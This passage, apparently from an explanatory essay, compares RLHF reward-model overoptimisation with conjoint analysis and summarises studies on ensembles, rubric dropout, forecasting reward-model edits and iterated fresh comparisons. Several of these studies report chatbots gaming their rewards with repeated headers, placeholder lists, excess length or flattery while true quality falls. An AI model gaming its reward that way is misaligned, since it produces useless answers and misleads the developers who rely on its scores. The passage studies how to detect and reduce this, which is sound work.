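The counterpart of a robust product line is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several reward models and uses their average or lowest score. This works if the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from data in which longer answers were better, they will all overrate an answer of 1,000 words. The laptop bag results suggest combining models that make different assumptions, because changing the type of model caused larger losses than resampling the respondents.

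*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested ensembles of reward models from successive rounds of training. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores did little better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, ensembles helped more and came close to the best method in the study. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so ensembles may be more useful in practice than the 70-million-parameter result suggests.

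### Attributes that nobody listed

Even a laptop bag whose value is overestimated can only combine the listed features. A chatbot in training can produce far more possible outputs, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ sequences of 100 words.

Rubrics come closest to a fixed attribute list. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to different medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

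The list stayed the same, but the chatbot learned new ways to satisfy it. "Well organised" is a judge's opinion, which a text can earn without being useful, whereas "two hours" in a train survey is a fact about the journey. Developers can rely more on facts in mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on such checks as a separate method that now complements RLHF.

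Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so exploiting any one criterion sometimes brought no reward. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. Peak scores hardly changed, and science scores still fell 16 points after the peak. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge.

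Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a list of features almost as a conjoint researcher would. They retrained copies of a reward model to give higher or lower scores for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. Eight copies, chosen by a fractional factorial design, were enough to separate the features' main effects. After fixing their forecasts, the researchers continued training six chatbots with each copy and with an unaltered control, for a total of 54 runs.

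One forecast used the change in the "price" of each listed feature, much as a market simulator uses part-worths. It explained 50% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps. The other needed no prices:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\, \mathrm{Cov}(f_k, \Delta r)$$

Here $s_k$ is the average amount of feature $k$ in the chatbot's responses, $f_k$ is the amount in one response, $\Delta r$ is the change in that response's score, and $\kappa$ is a fitted constant. The covariance is taken across responses to the same prompt. If the responses that gain most from the new scoring also tend to be long, the chatbot will write longer ones. This forecast explained 82% of the change, and the difference between the two came from length, which had no estimated value on the list. Adding up the estimated values also failed because the effects of the features were not additive. Deleting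 headers and bold text lowered the original score by 0.17 and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

The second forecast gives developers a useful check before training, but it has limits. It can predict a change in length only if someone measures length. The researchers also used it to predict how edits would change the gap between the reward and a stronger judge's score. It ranked the edits almost perfectly for the first 30 steps. By step 200 the order had reversed for the eight altered copies, though it still held for real upgrades of the reward model. Length ran out of control in two of the eight copies, so Wang and colleagues excluded them under a rule they had set beforehand. The 82% therefore leaves out the most extreme cases, which a developer would most want to foresee.

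### Fresh comparisons instead of a market test

A company can sell a new product in a few shops before launching it everywhere. Similarly, a developer can have annotators compare the trained chatbot's answers, add those comparisons to the data and train a new reward model. If the chatbot has learned to flatter because flattery scores well, the new data will contain flattering answers that annotators can reject, even if nobody had listed flattery as an attribute.

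Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this, with a larger reward model in place of annotators. In the first round, the true score eventually fell below its starting level. By the fourth, it stayed above that level even when the chatbot had moved just as far. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but using only the newest ones also gave a large improvement, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Starting each round from the original model was most reliable, because chatbots that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. In another small simulation, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) found that repeated rounds didn't reach the true optimum on their own but came close with a modified penalty.

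Fresh comparisons are the safeguard for reward models that deals most directly with attributes nobody listed. But unlike a laptop bag after its market test, a chatbot changes with every round of training, so the developer has to keep testing. The annotators also have to notice what is wrong, which the customers in the simulated television shop couldn't do until after the purchase.
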